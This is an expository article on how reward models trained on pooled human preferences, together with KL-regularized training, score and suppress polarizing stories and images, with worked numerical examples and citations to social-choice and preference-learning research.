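# Polarizing creative works under reward models trained on pooled preferences

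## What is a pooled reward model, and what makes a work polarizing?

A reward model is a model, usually a neural network, that gives an output such as a story or an image a score predicting how much people will like it. Developers fit it to human judgments, then use its scores to tune a generator, the model that writes the stories or draws the pictures. Most reward models are pooled, meaning developers combine many people's judgments in one dataset and keep no record of who made which. Pooling does little harm when people agree. Stories, films and pictures are harder to score this way because some of them delight one part of an audience and repel another, and a single number has to represent both reactions.

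### Tuning a creative model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and fit a reward model to them. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

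The judgments can also come from forum votes instead of hired raters. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for short fiction from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum whose members write stories in answer to prompts and vote on each other's work. Each training example pairs two stories and counts the one with more upvotes as the winner. The team dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and required a gap of at least 25% between the two counts. They also kept a pair only if the winner was posted later, since older stories have had longer to gather votes. That left 43,827 pairs. On 2,480 separate test pairs, the model picked the story with more upvotes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose chatbot acting as judge.

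An upvote count combines many readers' votes before any model uses it. An upvote also doesn't record how much the reader liked the story, so a story its voters adored can get only as many upvotes as one its voters thought was decent. The 78% therefore measures agreement with a crowd, not how well the score predicts any one reader's opinion.

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, assembled about 100,000 pairs for a similar model, but readers' own choices decided only about 6,000 of them. In those pairs, both stories come from human writers on the Chinese site Douban, and the more widely read one wins. In about 30,000 others, a human story beats a machine's deliberately flawed rewrite of it. About 10,000 pairs compare a machine continuation written with access to the human original to one written without it. In the remaining pairs, a little over half by subtraction, a language model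 wrote both stories and another model picked the winner.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the generator to raise its average score. A generator under that pressure alone can drift a long way from ordinary stories or pictures, towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a term that charges the generator for moving away from its starting distribution of outputs. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, write the goal for image models as

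$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $p$ is the tuned generator's distribution over outputs, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution before tuning, and $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(p(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ over the tuned generator's outputs. It equals zero when tuning has changed nothing, and it grows as the generator comes to favour outputs that it used to produce rarely. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps $p$ close to $p_{\text{ref}}$. (Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse, so a large $\beta$ in their notation means a weak penalty.) For image models, developers usually approximate the penalty by measuring how far the tuned model's sampling steps depart from the original's, which controls the finished images only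 indirectly. Passaro and colleagues warn that aggressive tuning often makes a model's images less varied and less like those it produced before.

A developer can also use a reward model to steer output without training the generator. In best-of-n, the generator produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and ranked them with their reward model. They asked 46 crowd workers to compare the top story with the bottom one, and the workers' preferences agreed with the ranking. Comparing the first of 64 stories with the last is easy, so the result doesn't show whether readers could tell the first from the fifth.

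### Two ways to fit the score

Most reward models that learn from comparisons rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two works with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring work a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances.

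Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair has a loss of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, and training reduces the total. If the reward model scores the chosen story 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected story 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total. Because a neural network computes each score from the text, it can also score a story that nobody has compared with another.

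This is still the usual choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) classes Bradley-Terry models as "conventional" reward models, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which tunes a large story generator by reinforcement learning, uses a Bradley-Terry reward as its standard baseline. The newer alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgment as text, often after a critique. The output format is different, but the training preferences are still pooled. Fein and colleagues trained a generative version on the same Reddit pairs, and it also reached 78% accuracy. When they made it write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%.

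A simpler alternative is to train the model to predict people's ratings. The usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the actual one. If ten people rate a story and the model must predict a single rating for all ten, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average of their ratings.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons for the same chatbot answers, so the two methods could be compared fairly. On a general test of reward models, the rating model scored 93.0, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model 91.5, and a Bradley-Terry variant that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7. Accuracy alone therefore gives no strong reason to pick either method, and the test has little bearing on taste in fiction because it covers chat, safety and reasoning. Comparisons did reveal finer distinctions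 than ratings. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Both kinds of score are loosely called mean-preference rewards because each reduces a population's liking to one number, but they can rank works differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting to ratings recovers average utility (how much readers value a work, on average), while pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks works by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a work wins against the others.

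Both methods treat disagreement in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard practice treats conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of a single truth. Wang and colleagues, for example, had three to five annotators mark each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They averaged the three most similar marks and discarded the 10% of tasks where even those three were too far apart, such as a task marked −3, −1, 2 and 3. They also excluded the 22% of cases where the average was zero. A standard measure of agreement between annotators, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This filtering is sensible for questions with better and worse answers, but applied to fiction it would discard many of the comparisons on which readers disagree most sharply.

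Fein and colleagues make a respectable case for pooling creative judgments. They argue that tastes in writing converge. Their evidence is that graduate writing programmes assign strikingly similar reading lists and that expert writers largely agree when they rank poems and prose. To the extent that tastes do converge, pooling many readers' judgments cancels out their individual quirks and leaves something like quality. The argument is weakest for works on which competent readers still disagree.

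### Equal averages, different works

Rating dispersion is how widely the ratings of one work spread. The usual measure is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Suppose ten readers each give a story 5 out of 10. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0. Another story gets five 1s and five 9s. Its mean is also 5, but every rating is 4 points from the mean, so the standard deviation is 4. A reward model that perfectly predicts the average rating gives both stories the same score, even though half of the second story's readers would urge their friends to read it and none of the first story's readers would.

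The standard deviation doesn't capture the shape of the spread. *The evolving perception of controversial movies* (Amendola, Marra and Quartin, 2015) identifies three shapes in the 1-to-10 ratings viewers give films on IMDb. Peaked ratings cluster around one value, flat ratings spread evenly over the scale, and polarized ratings cluster around two separate values, as for a "love-hate movie". The paper divides each film's standard deviation by 4.5, the maximum possible, reached when half the ratings are 1s and half are 10s. Perfectly flat ratings score 0.64, so the paper treats any film above that as polarized. The story with five 1s and five 9s would score 0.89.

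By that measure, love-hate films are uncommon. The study covers 19,017 films with at least 1,000 ratings each. Of those with fewer than 50,000 ratings, 606 (3.6%) pass the threshold, and only five of the more popular films do. These figures probably understate how far tastes differ, because people who expect to hate a film mostly don't watch or rate it.

### Three sources of spread

A wide spread of ratings can arise in three ways, and it helps to write down where each one enters. Let $x_{ij}$ be the rating that reader $i$ gives work $j$:

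$$x_{ij} = a_i + b_i u_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The term $u_{ij}$ is the reader's utility for the work. The numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ describe how that reader converts utility into points, and $e_{ij}$ is rater noise, the part of the rating that would change if the same reader rated the same work again.

The term $u_{ij}$ includes differences in taste. One reader finds a plotless novel hypnotic, another finds it unbearable, and neither would change their opinion by next month.

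The terms $a_i$ and $b_i$ represent differences in how raters use the scale. Two critics may both think a book is the best of the year, yet one gives it 10 while the other, who never goes above 7, gives it 7. This increases the spread of ratings even though the critics agree about the book. Amendola and colleagues cite earlier research in which American raters tended to use the ends of the scale and Chinese raters tended to avoid them, although their own IMDb data showed no strong difference between American users and the rest. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because readers only pick the work they prefer and don't use a rating scale.

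Noise is harder to remove because a pooled dataset can look identical whether readers are noisy or divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues model a noisy reader as someone with a fixed underlying utility for each item plus a random error, and a divided population as people with different utilities. Suppose story A beats story B in 60% of comparisons. This could mean that 60% of readers always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or that every reader leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives A the same lead in both cases, about 0.41, so its scores can't distinguish a story with a devoted minority of readers from one that is slightly weaker.

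A work is polarizing when differences in taste lead one substantial group of readers to rate it very high and another to rate it very low, and both groups would rate it the same way if asked again. Widely spread ratings are a reason to suspect such a split, but confirming it requires records of who judged what, and preferably repeat judgments from the same people.

*Napoleon Dynamite* (2004), a low-budget comedy about an awkward Idaho teenager, is a cult film known for dividing viewers. Fortune's *top 10 lists galore* (2009) ranked it fourth among films that viewers equally loved and hated, based on an analysis by Benji Smith, a contestant in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict customers' film ratings. *Lost in Translation* ranked first, but the next two were the more conventional *Pearl Harbor* and *Miss Congeniality*, so a film can divide its audience without being unusual.

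Thomas Pynchon's experimental novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973) split professional readers. EBSCO's *Pynchon's Gravity's Rainbow Is Published* describes an encyclopedic, genre-mixing book that critics both praised and condemned. The Pulitzer judges also disagreed, and the views on both sides seem considered. According to Time's *The Pulitzer Flap*, the three fiction jurors reported that no other novel of the year began to compare with it in "scale, originality and sustained intellectual interest". One member of the board above them called it "confusing and confused, written in incomprehensible language", and the board recommended giving no fiction prize.

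A pooled reward model would give a book like that a single score. What happens to such works when developers train a generator to raise that score? Should the model score them differently?

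## How does a pooled Bradley-Terry model score a work that some readers love and others hate?

Suppose every reader finds Story S mildly acceptable and gives it a utility of 0, while 40% of readers love Story P and give it +6, and the other 60% dislike it and give it −2. P has the higher average utility, at 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, but a pooled Bradley-Terry model scores it lower than S.

Suppose each reader's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with that reader's own utilities as the scores. A fan, for whom P leads by 6, picks P 99.75% of the time. A reader who dislikes P picks it 11.92% of the time. The pooled dataset keeps only the overall share:

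$$P(\text{P} \succ \text{S}) = 0.4 \times 0.9975 + 0.6 \times 0.1192 = 0.471.$$

With S's score at 0, P needs a score of ln(0.471/0.529), or about −0.12, to reproduce this share. If every reader had a utility of 1.2 for P, the average utility would be the same, but readers would pick P 77% of the time instead of 47.1%.

More enthusiasm from the fans barely helps:

| Fans' utility for P | Average utility of P | P's share of choices | Fitted reward |
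|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.0 | 45.3% | −0.19 |
| +6 | 1.2 | 47.1% | −0.12 |
| +12 | 3.6 | 47.2% | −0.11 |
| +100 | 38.8 | 47.2% | −0.11 |

Fans already pick P 99.75% of the time, so that rate can rise by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Even if the fans' utility for P rose without limit, P's overall share would not exceed 47.2%. Reducing the dislike raises P's share much more. If the 60% who dislike P gave it −1.5 instead of −2, P would win 50.8% of comparisons and rank above S.

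The result also depends on the share of readers who are fans. If P has a utility of +6 for fans and −2 for other readers, it has the higher average utility once more than 25% of readers are fans, but it needs about 43% to win most comparisons. Between those two percentages, the pooled model scores S higher even though P has the higher average utility.

### Ranking by Borda count

With two stories, the fitted score just restates a win rate. With many, the model has to reconcile all the win rates at once, which produces the Borda ranking that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified (their Theorem 3.1). Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the scores that minimise the training loss, a small change to any one story's score leaves the loss flat. That condition works out to

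$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn rival story and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The left side is the share of comparisons that story $y$ really wins, and the right side is the share that the fitted scores predict. Since the right side rises with $r(y)$, a story that wins more often must have a higher score.

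Siththaranjan and colleagues also show what this does to one reader's opinion (Proposition 3.5). Let $F_i$ be the function that turns reader $i$'s utility for a work into a percentile, meaning the share of all the works in the pool that this reader likes less. Then

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big].$$

Average utility is the mean of $u_i(y)$ across readers, while Borda count converts each utility into a percentile before averaging. If a reader's utilities follow a bell curve, the conversion is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Going from an average story to one that is one standard deviation better gains 34 percentile points. Going from two standard deviations above average to three gains only about 2, so a story that changes a reader's life counts for hardly more than one the reader liked a lot.

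Percentiles have the advantage of not depending on how a reader uses a scale, so a reader with strong opinions about everything gets no more influence than a reader with mild ones. Averaging utilities instead requires assuming that one reader's +6 and another's −2 are on the same scale.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that needs no utilities. Five people rank three colours. Three of them put blue first, red second and green last. The other two put red first, green second and blue last. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins because nobody puts it last, even though blue is the majority's favourite.

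Halpern and colleagues conclude that Borda generally "downranks polarizing responses" and favours compromises that no group strongly opposes. They also repeat a classic criticism of the rule, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and opposition. Their evidence comes from voting theory rather than experiments on stories or images, and the tendency has exceptions.

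### What comparisons can't recover

Borda count and average utility sometimes give the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that pooled fitting ranks works by average utility if readers' deviations from each work's average utility are independent across works and have the same distribution for every work. The shape of that distribution must also satisfy a mild condition. Ordinary noise may come close to this case, in which the random scatter around the average is the same for every story and so cancels out.

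Polarizing works violate the condition because readers disagree about them more than about other works. Apart from noise in people's choices, every reader's deviation is zero for S, while for P it is +4.8 for fans and −3.2 for everyone else. Independence is also doubtful in fiction, since a reader who loves one plotless novel is more likely to love another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with items numbered from 0 to 1. Every reader gets utility $a$ from item $a$ if $a$ is below 0.8. If $a$ is 0.8 or higher, half the readers get $2a$ and the other half get nothing. The average is $a$ in both ranges, so scores that matched average utility would form a straight line. The scores from ordinary preference learning departed from that line and closely followed the Borda count.

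The size of the drop follows from the definition. A safe item worth $a$ has a Borda count of $a + 0.1$, and a divisive item worth the same has $0.5a + 0.05$. The best item, a divisive one worth 1.0, therefore ties with a safe item worth 0.45. The test uses a toy problem, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real works behave this way.

In general, no algorithm can recover the average values from the same comparisons (Theorem 3.4). Suppose every reader values Story A at 0. In one population, half the readers value Story B at +3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In another, half value it at +1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If readers always pick the story they prefer, both populations split evenly between A and B. B should rank above A in the first population and below it in the second, but the comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must get one of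 the two wrong.

Noisy choices carry a little more information, because a reader with a weak preference changes their mind more often. A developer needs several choices from the same person to use that information. If every reader compared S and P twice, about 41% would pick P both times, compared with only 22% if the readers weren't divided and each picked P 47.1% of the time.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats are needed to rank items by average utility. They study chatbots, but the mathematics would be the same for stories. With a simple method, the number of repeats grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two items. Their better methods need only about $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats, and they prove that no method can improve on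 that rate. So a modest number of repeats per reader could be enough if there are enough readers.

Current datasets rarely have even that. Aiyer and Shao point to an early release from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, which had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Their proof also assumes that repeated choices are independent. Someone who remembers hating a story will probably just give the same answer again, which confirms that the dislike is stable but reveals nothing about its strength. (Later sections take up other sources of information, such as response times and reward models that output a distribution.)

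### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility a method can lose using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any choice of output could achieve by the average utility of what the method chooses. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 4 may achieve only a quarter of it.

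Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a reader prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_A - u_B))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (The paper calls this number β, but here β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) On this scale, the running example has $\eta = 8$. Fans give P a utility of 1, everyone else gives it 0, and all readers give S 0.25. P averages 0.4, so choosing S instead divides average utility by 1.6.

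Other populations are much worse. If each user provides a single comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 4 when $\eta = 8$. Their worst case looks a lot like a cult work. Suppose 3.8% of readers give one story a utility of 1 and every other story 0. The remaining readers give the cult story 0 and each of the others 0.01. The cult story's average is four times that of any rival, yet it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other story. Nothing in the data singles it out, so with a large pool of stories a method can do little better than guess.

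The bound grows with $\eta$, so the worst case gets worse as raters become more careful. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain why in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Strength of feeling can be inferred only from how often people waver, so choices that follow utilities perfectly no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

Borda count has higher distortion than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, but their upper bound grows with $\eta^2$, which left a wide gap. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of that gap by proving that Borda's distortion is at most twice the minimum above. For $\eta = 8$, this lowers the upper bound from about 16 to about 8. These bounds assume the generator is free to output only the top-scoring work. If there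 is a limit on how far it can move from its starting distribution, the distortion of ordinary reward-model training can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and for some ways of selecting the pairs it is unbounded.

The method that achieves the minimum, with or without that limit, is Nash learning from human feedback. It skips the single score and works from the win rates directly. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a random reader prefers an output from generator $\pi$ to one from generator $\pi'$. Nash learning looks for

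$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the generator that does best against its toughest opponent. Where one work beats every other, $\pi^\star$ always produces that work. Where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it produces a mixture of the three.

Nash learning helps polarizing works when a majority loves them. In the colour example, it picks blue, which beats both other colours by three votes to two. But it would still choose S over P, because S wins 52.9% of their comparisons. The guarantee limits the worst loss over all populations and does not specially protect a minority's favourite.

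A system that can tell readers apart can give P to its fans and S to everyone else. This yields an average utility of 2.4, twice what P yields when everyone gets it. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to test a method that takes group membership into account. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Nash learning, which serves everyone from the same distribution, had a distortion of 1.28 in its worst-served group, compared with 1.08 for the group-aware method. Four coffees are a weak test for fiction, but the data come from real differences in taste, and the losses are far smaller than the theoretical worst cases.

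### When a divisive work comes out ahead

A pooled model tends to mark down polarizing works. The simplest exception is a work with enough fans. If the two groups in the running example swap sizes, so that 60% of readers give P +6 and 40% give it −2, P wins 64.6% of its comparisons with S and gets a reward of about +0.60.

Even a majority isn't always enough, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three works, in which readers always pick the one they prefer:

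| Work | Utilities | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of readers, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats B and C with 60% of the vote each, and its average is more than double B's. A still finishes second because B beats C with 90% of the vote. The relative ranking of two works therefore depends on which other works are in the pool.

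That dependence can also help a divisive work when the competition is strong. Suppose the original S and P are joined by a Story R, to which every reader gives +3. S, which everyone finds acceptable, beats R only 4.7% of the time. P beats R 38.5% of the time because P's fans prefer it even to R. Averaged over both rivals, P wins 42.8% of its comparisons and S wins 28.8%, so P gets the higher score even though S still beats it head to head.

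Gölz and colleagues use the same effect to build their exponential case. Almost all the comparisons are against an option that most people love but the generator can hardly ever produce. Of the two options the generator can produce, one gives the majority a little utility, and the other delights a tiny minority and gives everyone else nothing. Ordinary training scores the minority's favourite higher and steers the generator towards it, although its average utility is far lower. So pooled fitting can overrate a divisive work as well as underrate it.

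The selection of pairs also matters when no set of scores can reproduce all the win rates, which can happen when readers are divided. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the closest fit, weighting each pair in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. Predictions for rare pairs can therefore be badly wrong while adding little to the total error.

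Near-duplicates also shift the weights. If the pool with R contains ten near-copies of S, S moves back above P. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, whose outputs tend to cluster around a few standard answers. If a generator's standard answer is bland, its samples may fill the comparison pool with near-copies of S. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones in the pool, but someone still has to decide when two stories count as similar.

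Flattening the extremes can also help a work that some readers strongly hate. Suppose 60% of readers mildly enjoy a comic story and give it +2, while the other 40% find it cruel and give it −6. Its average utility is −1.2, well below S. Yet it beats S in 52.9% of comparisons and gets a reward of +0.12, equal in size and opposite in sign to P's. If the 40% gave it −100, it would still win 52.8%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that underweighting extremes can hurt a minority with a great deal at stake, but also that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

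The Borda order only approximates how a real reward model ranks works, because the Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every work. Real reward models are trained on a limited number of comparisons, and a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a strange story's score depends partly on what people thought of similar stories. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for one simple class of reward model, this sharing can even make the model rank a response below another that every annotator likes less.

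In the other departure, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. They then record P's 47.1% against S as a loss, as if no reader had chosen P. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks works by how many rivals they beat by majority vote. The change helps works with a narrow majority, such as Work A in the table, and hurts works with a large minority.

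### Would average ratings do better?

A model trained to predict ratings can misrank P and S because rating scales have a top and a bottom. If ratings matched utilities, the model would give P 1.2 and S 0, ranking them correctly by average utility. Suppose instead that readers use a scale from 1 to 10 and everyone gives S a 5. If one unit of utility is worth one point, P's fans would give it 11 but are limited to 10, and the other readers give it 3. P averages 5.8 and ranks above S. If one unit is worth two points, the fans still give P 10, but the others give it 1. P then averages 4.6 and ranks below S.

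A fan can rate P at most 5 points above S. If 40% of readers are fans, this adds at most 2 points to P's average, which the other 60% can cancel by marking P down 3⅓ points each. The top of the scale therefore limits enthusiasm much as the S-shaped curve does, though less severely in this example, because fans can still distinguish a 7 from a 10. Ratings also reintroduce differences in how people use a scale.

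In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that neither choices nor ratings accurately measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Nearly everyone may choose an answer because it corrects a spelling mistake or because it corrects a medical error, and the Bradley-Terry model gives both corrections the same importance. Ratings are also flawed, because 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than 5 out of 5. Whitfill and Slocum instead collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. On held-out data, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices. Labelers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing.

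An amount of money has no maximum, so P's fans could at least express their full +6. But the labelers only stated amounts and didn't pay them, and the answers they compared came from chatbot conversations, not fiction. Whitfill and Slocum also aim to serve only the developer's preference, and leave aside how to combine different people's preferences. To put labelers on a common scale, they suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. For fiction, this would shrink the amounts of a reader who feels strongly about everything. Whether it should depends on how to compare readers, a question Borda count avoids by using percentiles.

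## How does training turn a small scoring penalty into inoffensive output?

In the running example, a pooled Bradley-Terry model scores Story P only 0.12 below Story S. This small gap matters because developers use the score to train the generator, and ordinary training turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The way developers collect judgments can also widen the gap before training starts.

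### From a gap in scores to a gap in output

Training under a KL penalty reaches its best solution when no small shift of probability from one story to another can raise the average reward minus the penalty. This requires $r(x) - \beta\log\big(p(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ to be the same for every story, which gives

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

So training divides the reward gap between two stories by $\beta$ and then exponentiates it. If the starting generator writes S and P equally often, the unrounded gap of 0.118 has these effects:

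| Strength of penalty (β) | P's share of output | Readers' average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 47.1% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 23.5% | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 8.6% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001% | 0.00 |

At $\beta = 1$, P's share of the output equals its share of readers' choices. Lowering $\beta$ further raises the average reward and lowers the average utility. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), the optimal policy writes S every time, however small the reward gap between S and P.

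The result also depends on how often the starting generator writes P. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training doesn't change the relative probabilities of two outputs with the same reward, and weakening the KL penalty doesn't help the rarer one. Suppose the generator starts out writing P only 10% of the time. If P and S had equal scores, P would stay at 10%. With its actual score, P falls to 3.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. At that setting, P would have to score 0.22 higher than S to become equally likely.

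Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the inoffensive output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that it passes on the starting model's biases and can wipe out a minority preference even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. Both accounts fit the formula. Only the penalty keeps P in the output, but P's share of the output matches the share of readers who chose it only if $\beta$ is 1 and the two stories start out equally common.

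Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method for image generators, can widen the gap further. It generates a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, show that this division magnifies trivial gaps when the scores are close together. In a group of four S's and four P's, each S would get +1 and each P −1, even if their raw scores differed by only 0.001. The paper proposes rewarding each image for the share of the other images in its group that it beats, according to a model that compares images in pairs. That wouldn't help P, because such a model only picks a winner, so S's 52.9% majority would count as a full win.

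Best-of-n also ignores the size of the gap. If a generator writes eight drafts, each equally likely to be S or P, the developer keeps P only when all eight are P, which happens once in 256 tries. Training would need a $\beta$ of about 0.02 to make P that rare. KL divergence, the usual measure of drift, is only 0.67 in this example, even though P has almost vanished. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that a formula often quoted for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is really an upper bound, which is 1.20 for eight drafts.

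That calculation assumes that every story of a given kind gets the same score. Real drafts vary, and if scores within each kind had a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of eight drafts would still be P-like about 46% of the time. The KL result is less sensitive to this variation. If both kinds have the same spread of scores, the ratio between them shrinks by the same factor as before, though real training may stop well short of the optimum.

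### Filtering for agreement

Many developers remove disagreement from their data before they fit a score. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *HPSv3* how they did this for an image reward model. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, with 80% agreement. Other annotators could label the main dataset only if they gave the right answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from those 600. Between 9 and 19 of these annotators then judged each new pair, and the team trained on pairs with a confidence above 95%. Confidence isn't simply the share of votes, since one pair had a confidence of 0.98 although only eight of its nine annotators agreed. The team presents the dataset's average agreement of 76.5%, up from 59.9% in an earlier dataset, as a sign of reliability.

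Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, object that this design discards disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would show up. By Ma and colleagues' breakdown, the filter covers 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs, or 43%, so Guo, Qian and colleagues overstate its reach when they describe it as covering all of them. Another 250,000 pairs came from the earlier dataset, which was screened by a model trained on hand-picked examples. The remaining 620,000 were random samples from two other datasets and choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves.

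Filtering out pairs that readers disagree on can also exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose nine random readers judge each of many pairs like S and P, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which at least eight agree, which is about 4% of them. A lopsided vote is more likely to favour the side that is already ahead, so S wins 70% of the remaining pairs, compared with 52.9% of individual choices. If the developer records one winner per pair, the fitted gap grows from 0.12 to 0.85. At $\beta = 0.1$, P's share of the output would then fall from 23.5% to 0.02%. Adding unfiltered pairs, as HPSv3 does, would weaken this effect.

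*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in preference datasets for language models came from causes such as vague requests and differences in response style. Filtering therefore does more harm than it would if the disagreements were mostly errors.

### A preference for familiar text

Even annotators who agree may be rewarding familiarity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and tend to think that text is better when it is easy to process. They model the reward as

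$$r(x) = r_{\text{true}}(x) + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the text, and $\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ stands for its familiarity. The idea is that a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, gives conventional writing a higher probability. The size of the bias is $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ is noise that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Putting this reward into the training formula gives

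$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta}.$$

An exponent above 1 makes common outputs more common. If two equally good stories start at 80% and 20%, an exponent of 2 moves them to 94% and 6%.

To test for the bias, the team took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the more familiar answer, meaning the one that was more probable under a base model, averaged over its word fragments. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. When the gap in familiarity grew by one standard deviation, the odds of the more familiar answer being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

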